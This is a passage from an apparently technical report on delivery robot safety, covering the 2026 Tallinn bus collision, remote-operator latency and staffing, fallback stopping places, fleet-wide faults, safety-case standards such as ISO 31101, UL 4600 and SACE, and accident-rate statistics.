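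Aaviksoo said that there were lessons to learn but that "exceptional situations do occur". A large fleet has to plan for them. Even if Starship's robots misread a signal only once in a million crossings, at 125,000 crossings a day one would still enter the road against the light about every eight days.

#### Whether the robot fled

The second dispute is about what happened after the collision. ERR's English service reported that the robot left before the police arrived (Loštšin, 2026, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," a Tallinn Transport official told the broadcaster (quoted in Wilkins). The bus company added that leaving an accident without meeting the legal duties of those involved may be an offence. Board member Andrei Novikov told ERR's Russian-language channel that the police had to establish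 what happened and would investigate why the robot drove away.

Starship denied that the robot had fled. According to The Machine Record, the company cited data from the robot showing that it moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. In 凤凰网's account, the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes and then contacted the support team, who moved it off the road. The difference in order matters because a robot standing on a dark road for ten minutes is a new hazard, while one beside the road is mostly a source of evidence that police would want kept at the scene.

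Both sides could be right about the departure. If the police took longer than ten minutes to arrive, the robot could have waited that long and left before they came. The robot's position log, the record of the support team's commands and the police's arrival time should settle it. The police need to get the first two from the company.

The word "fled" also wrongly suggests that the robot, like a driver who leaves an accident, knew that people might be hurt. When a bus blocks a robot's path, a collision goes undetected unless the robot's software recognises it or a remote operator looks at the cameras. Even then, the operator may see only the outside of a stationary bus and not the people on its floor. After any contact with a vehicle, the operator should therefore keep the robot nearby, call the emergency services and ask whether anyone on board needs help.

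Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. This removed the immediate danger there, as the corrected map did in Pittsburgh, but other junctions also have bright advertisements. Traffic lights that sent their state by radio would be a more general remedy, because the robot could compare the message with its camera image and stay on the pavement if the two did not match.

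#### Why a light robot could injure bus passengers

In an earlier collision in Tallinn, in April 2020, a robot struck the wheel of a turning bus. Nobody was hurt. The 2026 accident was worse because the driver had time to react.

A simple calculation shows the driver's difficulty. Treat a standing passenger as a rigid body that tips over when the bus slows faster than:

a = gb/h

Here g is gravitational acceleration, b is the horizontal distance from the passenger's centre of mass to the front edge of their feet, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b = 0.15 m and h = 1 m, the limit is about 1.5 m/s². A passenger holding a rail can withstand more, and one looking at a phone may withstand less.

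| Braking | Distance to stop from 40 km/h, after the driver reacts | Likely effect on a passenger who is not holding on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 41 m | At the limit of balance |
| 5 m/s² | 12 m | Falls |

If a robot enters the road 20 metres ahead, the driver can't avoid it by braking gently. The driver also has no time to tell whether the low shape is a robot, a dog or a child, so braking hard is the right response.

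The energy that hurt the passengers came from the bus. A 12-tonne bus at 40 km/h carries about 740,000 joules, roughly 12,000 times as much as an empty Starship robot at full speed. The IEC draft ties the reliability a robot needs to the robot's own kinetic energy, which would underrate this hazard because the traffic determines how bad an accident on a crossing can be.

### What speed and weight limits could have prevented

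Most laws on delivery robots begin with limits on speed and weight. These limits reduce the harm when a robot runs into someone, but few of the accidents since 2025 were of that kind.

| Incident | Who or what came to harm | Would a lower speed or weight limit have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| West Hollywood, 2025 | A wheelchair user lost the way through | No, because a slow, light robot can still block a pavement |
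| Miami, January 2026 | The train hit the robot | Not with the breakdown, though a lighter robot is easier to carry off the tracks |
| Chicago, March 2026 | Two bus shelters | Partly, because a gentler impact is less likely to break glass |
| Jersey City | A cyclist | Possibly, depending on how the robot was moving |
| Chicago, August 2026 | Pavement users lost space | No |
| Tallinn, October 2026 | Up to nine bus passengers | No |

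In Tallinn, a lower speed could have increased the robot's exposure to traffic. At half its usual speed, the robot would take about 8 seconds to cross the same 7 metres and would need to detect a bus 87 metres away instead of 44.

None of these people needed to be a customer to be put at risk, and the bus passengers had no contact with the robot. A company that counts only the people its robots have struck could record the Tallinn accident as a collision with no injuries. A city should therefore require reports of any injury in which a robot's movement or position played a part, including injuries from a fall on a bus, a cyclist's swerve or a wheelchair user's detour into traffic.

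### Permits, pilots and bans

Chicago allows delivery robots under a pilot programme. A pilot gives a city more influence than permanent permission would, because the operator needs the city's agreement to continue. But the city can only learn from a pilot what someone collects data on. Residents have petitioned Chicago to pause the programme and complained to the city about individual robots.

Complaints can reveal problems that accident reports leave out, such as a blocked ramp or a robot that forces someone into the road. But they are a poor measure of how often these problems happen, because many people do not know where to complain, and a widely shared video can produce a burst of complaints about one street. The city could make the records more useful by asking for the place, the time and the robot's number, then comparing each complaint with the operator's position data.

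Other cities have gone further. San Francisco banned delivery robots in 2017, and Toronto's council voted in December 2021 to keep them off pavements and cycle lanes. In the UK, the walking charity Living Streets has called for a ban on pavement robots. State laws often limit American cities' freedom to impose such bans.

Where a city can set conditions, the recent accidents suggest several that would add to the usual limits:

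- The robot does not enter a crossing unless it can both read the signal and detect approaching traffic. If either is uncertain, it stays on the pavement.
- The operator tests each crossing after dark and tests it again when someone installs a bright sign nearby.
- The fleet manager limits the number of robots on each stretch of pavement, according to its clear width.
- The map marks bus shelters and other glass as solid, and excludes railway crossings unless the operator has a tested way to clear a broken robot from the tracks.

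These conditions cost money to check. A city without the staff to check them may rely on the operator's word, which is one reason a simple ban appeals to some people.

### Who should have the pavement

One argument for banning robots from pavements is that pedestrians have few other places to walk. Companies benefit from using the pavement, usually without any benefit to the people who have to step aside. Accident counts probably miss most minor contacts, like those filmed at Northern Arizona University. A ban is also easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether a robot is on the pavement, but not whether its software can recognise a red light.

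The weakness of a ban is that the deliveries would still be made, some of them by car. A 1,500 kg car at 30 km/h has over 800 times the kinetic energy of an empty Starship robot at full speed. A ban could therefore make pavements easier to use while making roads more dangerous.

Disability advocates have a more specific complaint, that robots can block the pavement whether or not they hit anyone. Someone who has to get to work every day and cannot use the road instead needs a pavement that is always passable. The evidence is mainly individual incidents, including those in Pittsburgh and West Hollywood, but the problem is easy to check by measuring the space a robot leaves. If it leaves less than 1.2 metres, it has narrowed the route below the American guideline. This supports keeping robots off narrow pavements and busy kerb ramps, but it is a weaker argument against robots on wide paths,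 and some disabled people may value the deliveries.

Operators reply that their robots are light and slow, replace car trips and have caused few reported injuries. Low weight and speed do much to limit harm from direct collisions with pedestrians, but little to address what happened in Tallinn or a blocked ramp. Starship's millions of deliveries are some evidence that serious injuries are infrequent, but not that minor falls and obstruction are, because people may never report them.

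The argument about cars depends on what each robot replaces. Robots reduce the total harm from deliveries if:

R < sC + (1 − s)B

R is the average harm from a robot delivery, C the harm from a delivery by car and B the harm from one by bicycle or on foot. The share of robot deliveries that would otherwise have gone by car is s. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 10 units and B is 2. If every robot delivery replaces one by car, robots reduce harm as long as R is below 10. If a quarter do and the rest replace deliveries by bicycle or on foot, R has to be below 4. The limit is lower still if a driver carries three orders in one trip, because C is then only a third of the trip's harm.

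Operators can measure s by comparing how restaurants sent their orders before and after the robots arrived. Even a favourable result could still be unfair, because fewer car trips mainly benefit people on the road, while the robots obstruct wheelchair users on the pavement. A city could reasonably accept robots on wide pavements with simple crossings and refuse them on narrow ones, even if the total harm would fall in both places.

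## What a robot does when it cannot continue

A delivery robot that cannot continue usually stops and waits for help. This suits a slow machine that carries no passengers. At 6 km/h it can halt in a little over a metre, and people on foot can generally walk round it. It can also stop without knowing where it is and without a network link, whereas driving to a better place requires at least a reliable position estimate and working sensors.

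A car that stops in a fast lane endangers the people in it and behind it, so robotaxi companies often design their vehicles to pull over. A delivery robot also endangers people when it stops where it blocks traffic or someone's only route.

### Where waiting is dangerous

A stop protects people from the robot's movement but not from its presence. That makes it a poor fallback in at least five places:

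- **A road crossing.** Drivers have to brake or swerve. If a lane carries 300 vehicles an hour, 125 of them have to avoid a robot that stands there for 25 minutes.
- **Railway tracks.** A train cannot swerve, as the accident in Miami showed.
- **A kerb ramp.** A wheelchair user may have no other way out of the road.
- **A fire exit.** People leaving through smoke can trip over a knee-high machine.
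- **A lift doorway.** The doors cannot close, so nobody else can use the lift.

Before it enters one of these places, the robot should therefore check that it can get out without help. It needs enough battery, a reliable estimate of its position and free space on the far side. If a fault then occurs but the wheels and sensors still work, the robot should carry on to that space, though it still has to stop for a person in its path.

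Waiting also fails when the robot does not resume after the problem is gone. The Star's article *Kicks, pranks, dog pee* (2022) describes several Starship robots stuck behind a pile of discarded electric scooters on a Los Angeles campus. Bystanders moved the scooters and were irritated when the robots did not respond. A light or a spoken message could have indicated whether the robots were waiting for a clear path or for a remote operator.

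### From slowing down to sending a person

The possible responses form a rough sequence. The robot can carry out the first three alone, and sometimes the fifth as well:

1. **Slow down.** The trigger is doubt, such as an uncertain position or a place where sensors work badly. After a Serve robot broke a Chicago bus shelter, the company changed its software to slow its robots near shelters, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026).
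2. **Make a protective stop.** The trigger is a person or obstacle in the way, or a fault. The stop lasts until the robot has confirmed that it can move safely.
3. **Retry or reroute.** The robot tries again after a pause or takes another path. This step needs a time limit, like the ten minutes after which the library's controller gives up on a lift.
4. **Ask a remote operator.** Robotaxis do this when their software cannot proceed or is unsure how to, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven American companies.
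5. **Move to a safer spot.** Several of those companies said that their vehicles often do this if they cannot reach an operator in time. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition".
6. **Send a person.** Someone goes to the robot and repairs it, restarts it or carries it away.

Whether the robot moves first or asks for advice first has to depend on where it is. On a wide path it can ask and wait for the answer, but on a crossing it should get to the pavement before asking.

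Cities mostly regulate the last step, the human response. The City of West Hollywood set a maximum response time of 25 minutes for incidents in its pilot. In Los Angeles, a company has two hours to remove a broken-down robot, according to Shmerling in the Palisadian-Post, a local newspaper. San Francisco Public Works was much stricter about tests, requiring a human operator to stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of the robot, about seven seconds' walk.

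Other limits apply to robots that stand idle. Los Angeles bans parking on the pavement, and the city transport department's (LADOT) *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) counts a robot as parked once it has been inactive in one place for more than an hour. Miami Today reports that a local ordinance sets a 30-minute limit, except for robots on an active delivery or retrieval. That exception could cover a robot that breaks down during a delivery, when a limit would be most useful.

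Two hours may be acceptable for a robot at the edge of a wide pavement, but it is far too long on a crossing or a ramp. A city could instead set the limit by place, allowing only a few minutes wherever a stopped robot would block traffic or an accessible route. To meet that limit, an operator would have to keep staff nearby or arrange for someone local to move the robot.

Los Angeles requires each robot to carry an identifier, a toll-free number and an email address, along with a sign in raised characters and Braille, so that passers-by can report a stranded robot. But LADOT requires the lights to stay on for only 90 seconds after a robot stops during a trip, so a broken robot could stand unlit for most of the two hours.

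### Stopping and moving in the draft standards

In the draft of ISO 13482, clause 6.2 covers stopping and the next clause covers interlocks, which are controls that prevent a robot from starting or restarting until certain conditions hold. Clause 6.10 covers moving a robot in an emergency, for example to free someone it has pinned or to clear an exit.

Both drafts cite IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines that defines three categories of stop:

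| Category | What happens | Consequence for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | It cannot drive away until something restores the power |
| 1 | The motors brake the robot, then lose power | The same, after a more controlled stop |
| 2 | The motors brake the robot and keep their power | It can drive away once it has checked its surroundings |

A protective stop that keeps the power on suits a crossing, because the robot can leave as soon as the danger has passed. For emergency stops, ISO's draft cites ISO 13850, which requires someone to reset the stop deliberately at the device that triggered it. This protects a person trapped under the robot, since nobody can restart it from a distance. But if a passer-by presses the button while the robot is in the road, somebody has to push it out.

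Brakes that lock when the power fails keep a robot from rolling down a slope, but they can also make it hard to push. Assuming a friction coefficient of 0.6, sliding a 132.5 kg robot with locked wheels over dry paving takes about 780 newtons, the weight of an 80 kg person. With the brakes released, pushing it on level ground takes about 30 newtons. The robot therefore needs a brake release that firefighters and building staff can find, but that a child would not pull by accident on a ramp.

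ISO devotes about three pages to stopping and less than one to emergency movement. A building owner should therefore ask the maker to demonstrate how someone unfamiliar with the robot can move it with its power off.

The IEC draft includes protective stop twice, as a safety function in clause 8.4 and as an operational mode in clause 14.8. The function stops the robot, and the mode determines what the robot may do once it has stopped. The distinction is useful because a robot that has stopped correctly can still cause harm by moving again too soon.

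Clause 14.9 adds an emergency evacuation mode, which could serve two purposes that may conflict. A robot in danger on a crossing needs to leave quickly, but a robot in a building that people are evacuating needs to keep out of their way, which may mean staying still. The fleet operator should ask the maker what triggers the mode, whether it works without a network, and where the robot goes. IEC covers both modes in a single page, which leaves much of this to the maker's own risk assessment.

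### Operators who advise and operators who drive

A remote operator can either advise a robot, by answering a question and leaving the software to carry out the movement, or drive it, by controlling the steering and speed directly. The difference affects how much delay is tolerable, how many robots one person can look after and who made the decision if something goes wrong.

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, describes the advisory method in *Advice, not control*. Its staff respond to requests rather than watching vehicles continuously, and the vehicle's software may use or reject their advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that staff could move a stopped vehicle in rare circumstances, although Waymo said they had never done so on American roads. Tesla told Markey's office that its operators can take control and drive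 at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Some local rules are written as if a person drives the robot. The City of Santa Monica's *Personal Delivery Devices* defines a device as having a human operator "actively and physically controlling" its movements. Read literally, this means each moving robot needs its own operator.

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. Under the advisory method, a vehicle asks for help because it cannot judge the situation, so it may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

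A robot's cameras can also mislead its remote operator. Two days after the Serve accident in Chicago, a Coco robot went through another bus shelter. Coco told reporters that dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to go through the shelter to avoid a post. The operator was not an independent check on the sensors. Coco then told its operators never to take a robot through a shelter, however clear the way looks. Marking shelters as solid on the map would still work if an operator forgot this rule.

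### What network delay does to remote driving

When an operator drives, the delay includes the time for the video to arrive, the person to react and the command to travel back. Published tests often measure only part of this. The distances below show how far a robot travels at 6 km/h during each delay, excluding human reaction time.

| Measurement | Delay | Distance at 6 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Command to a vehicle over 5G, one way | 23 ms | 4 cm |
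| Camera to screen, plus the 5G network | 170–180 ms | 0.3 m |
| Vehicle to operator and back over 4G | 400 ms | 0.7 m |
| One robotaxi company's worst case, one way | 500 ms | 0.83 m |

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports the shortest delay, but it timed commands and vehicle data, not video. It concluded that the system should allow safe remote driving at moderate to high speeds. That conclusion is too strong, because a command that arrives in 23 milliseconds is of little use if the operator is responding to outdated video.

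In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured video delay. They flashed a light in front of a camera and timed how long it took to appear on a screen, which was usually 150 to 160 milliseconds. The 5G network in Modena, Italy, typically added 18 to 20 milliseconds. They call the total viable, although it exceeds the target of 100 to 150 milliseconds that they cite for remote driving. The total also excludes the operator's reaction time and the time the command takes to travel back.

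Lost data may matter more than the average delay. On most of the Modena route, nearly all the 5G packets arrived, but only about 90% arrived in some places among tall buildings and at complex junctions. A delivery robot is also more likely to need help at a complex junction than on a straight path.

Older networks are slower. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), data took about 100 milliseconds to travel from the operator to the vehicle over 4G and 300 to come back. Robotaxi companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds to Markey's office. May Mobility had the longest worst-case delay in the table, though its average was no more than 140 milliseconds. An operator used to the average delay may therefore steer badly when it suddenly triples.

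In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers drove a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while the researchers delayed the commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds and recorded brain activity. The volunteers slowed down and strayed further from the route as the delay grew. When each delay was compared with the next longer one, the first statistically significant drop in speed and accuracy was between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

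The researchers suggest a maximum delay of 400 milliseconds, partly because they found no significant difference between 400 and 500. That limit looks too high for a robot near pedestrians. The volunteers were already driving worse at 300, and a test of ten people can easily miss a real difference. The volunteers were also young, with an average age of 23.

At 6 km/h, a robot travels 0.83 metres during a half-second delay. An attentive operator may need another second to react. With the earlier braking figures, the robot would take 3.2 metres to stop, compared with 1.2 metres when its own sensors trigger the brakes. Collision avoidance therefore has to stay on board, even while a person is driving. To stop within 1.2 metres under an operator's control, the robot would have to travel at about 2.6 km/h.

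The robot should also stop by itself when it no longer receives commands, unless it is somewhere it must not wait. If the cut-off is 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 6 km/h travels half a metre before it begins to stop.

Sometimes the operator has to overrule a sensor, for example when the robot treats tall grass as a wall. This removes the protection that makes delay tolerable, so the robot should allow it only at very low speed, for a short distance, and with every other sensor still able to stop the wheels.

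### How many operators a fleet needs

The average number of busy operators is:

n = Rh/60

Here R is the number of robots and h is the minutes of help each needs per hour. If 100 robots each need two minutes of help an hour, they occupy 3.3 operators on average. Requests do not arrive evenly, so four operators may not be enough.

The table uses Erlang's queueing formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres. It assumes that each robot makes an average of one request an hour, that requests arrive at random, and that their lengths vary around an average of two minutes. The last column shows how long the same operators would take to clear a single fault that stops all 100 robots.

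| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait, all requests | Time to clear 100 stopped robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 5 | 33% | 24 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 6 | 15% | 7 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 20 | Almost none | Almost none | 10 minutes |

Adding a fifth operator cuts the average wait by 80% on an ordinary day but saves only ten minutes in an outage, when the average robot would still wait 19 minutes for help. Hiring 20 operators for a rare event would be expensive, since more than 16 of them would normally be idle. It is usually better to make sure that most robots can wait safely without help.

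Operators can also take urgent requests first. If three of the 100 robots are on crossings and the software puts them at the top of the list, five operators can help all three at once. If the list is in random order, one of those robots could wait more than half an hour.

Robotaxi fleets already have far fewer remote helpers than vehicles. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 vehicles, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If every vehicle needed two minutes of help at once, the agents would take about 86 minutes to help them all.

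None of the seven companies told Markey's office how often its vehicles need help. A city needs that number to judge whether a delivery company has enough operators. It could ask the company for the number of help requests per robot-hour, their average length and the longest wait each month, all of which the company's software can record.

### Faults that stop a whole fleet

The queueing formula assumes that robots get into trouble independently, but a power cut, a network failure or a bad software update can affect all of them at once.

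In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one vehicle, but so many asked at once that requests backed up, and some delayed replies added to the congestion.

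The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More staff would not have helped a vehicle that could not contact them.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Operators may then have to free the vehicles in a certain order, which is hard if the system treats each one separately. Robots can also block one another on a path, as with the Starship robots behind the scooters. If five robots are in a line, advising the one at the back doesn't help until the one in front has moved.

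Waymo eventually told its vehicles to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also began updating the fleet to give vehicles more information about regional power cuts. A delivery company can prepare a similar command, but each robot also needs a version it can carry out alone, because the command may never arrive.

Three kinds of shared fault need different preparation.

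**Network loss.** Each robot should store the waiting places along its route before it sets off. If its connection fails, it goes to the nearest one it can safely reach. A rule that stops every robot at once would leave some on crossings. A second mobile network helps if only one provider fails, but a power cut can disable both.

If the map wrongly puts a waiting point on a kerb ramp, every robot on that route will wait on the ramp. The fleet manager should therefore close the point to all robots after one confirmed complaint, even if nobody has worked out the cause yet.

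The usual precaution against a bad software update is to update a few robots first. If the new version stops five robots, five operators can deal with them in two minutes. But a small trial can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears once in 1,000 trips and five robots each make 20 trips a day, the chance of finding it on the first day is about 10%. The operator should keep the old version ready and change software only while robots are at their station. The Chicago cluster in August 2026 began at a station when several robots changed route together.

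A common interface between robots and scheduling software could make it easier to send such commands to robots of different makes. The IEC is drafting a standard for this interface, which the British standards body published in February 2026 as *Interface requirements of autonomous cargo e-Transporters and cloud platform scheduling system*. But if several companies use the same scheduling platform, its failure could stop all their fleets.

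### Waiting places on the example trip

A single power cut could disable the traffic signal, the network, and building B's door and lift all at once. At every stage of its trip, the robot therefore needs a place to wait that does not depend on any of them.

| Stage | Safe waiting place | If the robot stops somewhere worse |
|---|---|---|
| Loading in building A | A marked bay away from the kitchen's exits | Kitchen staff release the brakes and push it into the bay |
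| Automatic door | Against the lobby wall, clear of the door and the way out | It finishes passing through if the far side is clear; otherwise staff hold the door and move it |
| Path | A paved area beside the walking route, away from benches and tactile paving | It moves to the edge at a crawl, or a remote operator guides it there |
| Road crossing | On the pavement, to one side of the kerb ramp | It continues to the space it checked on the far side; if it cannot move, the operator alerts the police and sends someone at once |
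| Door into building B | Under cover beside the entrance, clear of its ramp | Building staff move it, using the brake release |
| Lift | In the lift lobby, to one side of the doors | If the lift is at a floor and the landing is clear, it gets out; if not, it stays still and building staff take over |
| Fifth-floor corridor | An alcove away from stairs, fire doors and office doors | The tenant's staff push it into the alcove |

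Someone has to inspect in person the places where a robot may wait for help, because a corner that looks empty on a map may hold a fire extinguisher or be where a blind resident follows the wall with a cane. Outdoors, the robot should leave at least 1.2 metres of clear width, and the place should be bright enough at night for people to see the robot. The robot also needs enough battery to keep its lights and radio working until help comes. The IEC draft treats an insufficient battery as a hazard in its own right.

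Each stopping place has limited capacity. A bay beside the path may hold two robots, but ten may be nearby when the network fails. The fleet manager can reserve a space for each robot before it leaves the building and delay the trip if none is free. This would reduce deliveries at busy times, so companies have a reason to skip it. A city or campus could make these reservations a condition of the permit.

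A fire alarm would put the lift out of service and leave a robot on the fifth floor with no way down. The robot should go to the alcove if the corridor is empty, or stop against the wall if people are already coming out. A robot 57 cm wide would leave only 93 cm of a 1.5-metre corridor clear, which is too little for many people to pass each other. The alcove therefore has to be close to the customer's door. If no alcove is close enough, the robot should hand over the meal in the lift lobby.

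## Showing that a whole service is safe

A robot's certificate does not cover the alcove on the fifth floor, the staff who know how to release the brakes, or the lift. The service can become less safe even if the robot stays the same, for example if the owner of building B lays a more slippery floor, the lift company updates its access control, or the fleet operator gives each remote operator twice as many robots. A software update also changes the robot's behaviour, and the robot may have been certified before the update.

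A service's safety also depends on other fleets. Even if two companies each keep to a limit of one robot per stretch of pavement, their robots can block a wheelchair user when they meet. Someone therefore has to take responsibility for the whole combination and show that it is safe.

### The service provider's duties under ISO 31101

Japan proposed ISO 31101, a standard for managing the safety of robot services, and ISO published it in November 2023. Earlier international standards addressed the makers of service robots but not the businesses that use them, according to *New International Standard for Safe Operation of Service Robots* (2023) from Japan's economy ministry, METI. On 23 March 2026, Japan adopted ISO 31101 without technical changes as a national standard, JIS Y 1001.

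The definitions in ISO's *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots — Safety management systems requirements* (2023) give the service provider, normally the fleet operator, broad responsibilities. Trials count as services, so the standard covers pilots. The "robot system" includes communication networks and any safeguards the provider installs. If the provider itself connects its robots to building B's lift, it therefore takes on the duties of a robot system supplier, including certifying the system against safety standards where necessary. If it hires another company for that work, the contract determines who has those duties.

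The standard follows a cycle that many management standards use:

1. **Plan.** The provider lists hazardous events and their causes, then decides how to reduce the risks. METI's example is a collision caused by worn brakes and poor maintenance.
2. **Do.** It trains staff, runs the service, considers third parties and prepares for emergencies.
3. **Check.** It measures safety and audits its own work.
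4. **Act.** It corrects what went wrong and looks for improvements.

Safety assurance has to continue after certification. A laboratory tests a robot in good condition, but only the people running the fleet can find out how its brakes perform once a winter of wet grit has worn them.

ISO suggests several measures of safety, including hours without an accident, near misses, emergency tests and staff with safety qualifications. Some of these measure effort more than safety. Near misses are more informative, but a rise can mean either that the robots are driving worse or that staff have become better at reporting.

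Several organisations can share the requirements as long as together they meet all of them, which suits a trip through two buildings with different owners. But ISO warns that a management system may not carry over directly to a different robot, place or group of users. An operator could also hold every meeting and audit on time and still send its robots across a dangerous junction. So the provider also has to make a safety case, which sets out why it believes this particular service is safe.

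### How to build a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. It also states the conditions under which the argument holds.

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging safety cases for autonomous products. It lists the topics a case must address but sets no pass mark and no benchmarks for road tests, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. Two companies can therefore conform to it while accepting different levels of risk.

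The standard suits delivery robots only partly. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), had detailed checklists for light road vehicles, although many items also apply to other ground vehicles. The third edition added lorries and still covers products that work without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Delivery robots rely on remote operators, so a fleet operator has to work out for itself much of how to show that remote operation is safe. The third edition also added requirements on behaviour after an incident. The maker of the robot in Tallinn would have had to plan what the robot should do after a bus hit it, had those requirements been applied.

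Carmakers can use other standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with a newer standard for automated driving, arguing that traditional standards for faults and functional shortcomings are not enough for highly automated vehicles.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), applies to autonomous systems in general. It divides the top claim in two: the system is safe within the conditions its makers designed it for, and it remains safe outside them. The second claim is essential for a robot that can end up outside those conditions when it goes through a door or snow starts to fall.

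The method has eight stages. The first defines the operating conditions in enough detail to reveal hazards. For example, "doors" is too vague because lidar may not detect a translucent one, and "people" may be too vague because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. Later stages cover hazardous situations, safe behaviour, requirements, design, failures, operation outside the defined conditions, and verification.

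To check the boundary of those conditions, the developer considers a robot approaching and crossing it in each direction. In each case, the robot may recognise the boundary too early, too late or not at all, or it may switch rapidly back and forth. At building B's entrance, a robot that keeps changing between indoor and outdoor settings could brake and accelerate in the doorway, so it should keep the more cautious settings for a minimum time.

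Handing control to a person needs its own safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who take over an automated car can take about 35 seconds to stabilise its steering. A remote operator who has just opened a robot's video feed also needs time to understand the scene. Operators can lose skills they rarely use, and they can override a robot that was behaving safely.

SACE covers work before deployment, and ISO 31101 complements it by covering daily operation. SACE also focuses on one autonomous system and does not explicitly address several working together. A safety case for one robot could easily miss events like the Chicago cluster that ABC7 San Francisco reported, in which several robots changed route at once.

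### Assuring a component that learns

The same university's AMLAS method deals with machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out six stages. For software that reads pedestrian signals, they could work like this:

1. Define what the component does and where, such as reading the signal at one crossing before the robot enters the road.
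2. Turn "do not cross on red" into measurable requirements for distance, darkness and competing lights.
3. Collect suitable images for training and testing, including illuminated advertisements and wet lenses.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Test it on images that it did not learn from.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements in the actual robot, with its own camera and computing delays.

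Their worked example is a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. The detector can recognise a sign correctly but misjudge its location, so a car staying on a motorway obeys a sign meant for vehicles leaving it. A pavement robot makes the same kind of mistake if it correctly recognises a green light but acts on one meant for someone else, and a high score for recognising colours would not rule this out.

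AMLAS focuses on models that developers train in advance on labelled examples. It does not primarily address generative AI, so a maker that uses a large language model to choose a robot's actions would need further safety arguments.

### What tests can show

No single test is enough for learned perception and navigation.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software handles many rare or dangerous situations | The simulated people, sensors or floors may be unrealistic |
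| Test course | How the real robot brakes and detects chosen objects | The tester knows what will happen and covers few situations |
| Supervised trial | How the robot copes with a real site | The supervisor may prevent the event that matters |
| Logged near misses | Where problems recur in daily service | The robot may not log something it failed to detect |

The lift experiments at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology illustrate the first weakness. The simulation tested when the robot should ask for help, so its results cannot support a claim about how well the robot presses buttons. The real robot often failed to press them.

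Supervised trials involve real people and surfaces, but many are small. In Munich, Samavi and colleagues' robot had its lowest takeover rate indoors, based on only two takeovers. If takeovers occur independently, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.25 and 7.5 per kilometre. That range includes the rate measured on campus, so the trial does not show that the robot was better indoors.

The field study by Schulze and colleagues has a similar limit. Their robot failed more often in the office building than in the care home, but it made so few trips that the difference could easily be due to chance.

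A takeover does not show that an accident would have happened. When a supervisor takes control a metre from a kerb, no one learns whether the robot would have stopped. Engineers can replay the recorded scene in simulation without the takeover, but they have to assume how nearby people would have reacted. They can also put cameras beside the path, as researchers did at Northern Arizona University, to record contacts that the robots' own records omit.

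### What an accident rate can show

Companies often present miles driven without an injury as evidence of safety. If harmful events happen independently at an average rate r per mile, the probability of none in N miles is:

P = e^(−rN)

Setting this probability to 5% gives r ≈ 3/N, the upper limit of the rate at 95% confidence. A company with no injuries in a million miles can therefore rule out injury rates above about three per million miles, but not a rate of one or two.

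| Events in a million miles | Rates per million miles compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 20 | 12 to 31 |

The first row gives a one-sided 95% limit, and the others give two-sided 95% ranges. If an operator's robots have broken one bus shelter in a million miles, the highest plausible rate is about 200 times the lowest. That record is not enough to tell whether the operator is safer than a competitor. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a change had halved its rate from one event per million miles, a company would need about 47 million miles before the change and 47 million after.

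The calculation also assumes that the company counted every event. If it learns of only one injury in ten, a single reported injury in a million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 56 per million miles. The company's definition of injury matters just as much, because a count of hospital visits, for example, would omit most bruises.

The miles also have to come from places similar to those where the service will run. A robot can drive on campus paths for months without boarding a lift, so ten million miles there would provide almost no evidence about how safely it uses lifts. For the example trip, rates per crossing, per door and per lift ride would be more useful than a rate per mile.

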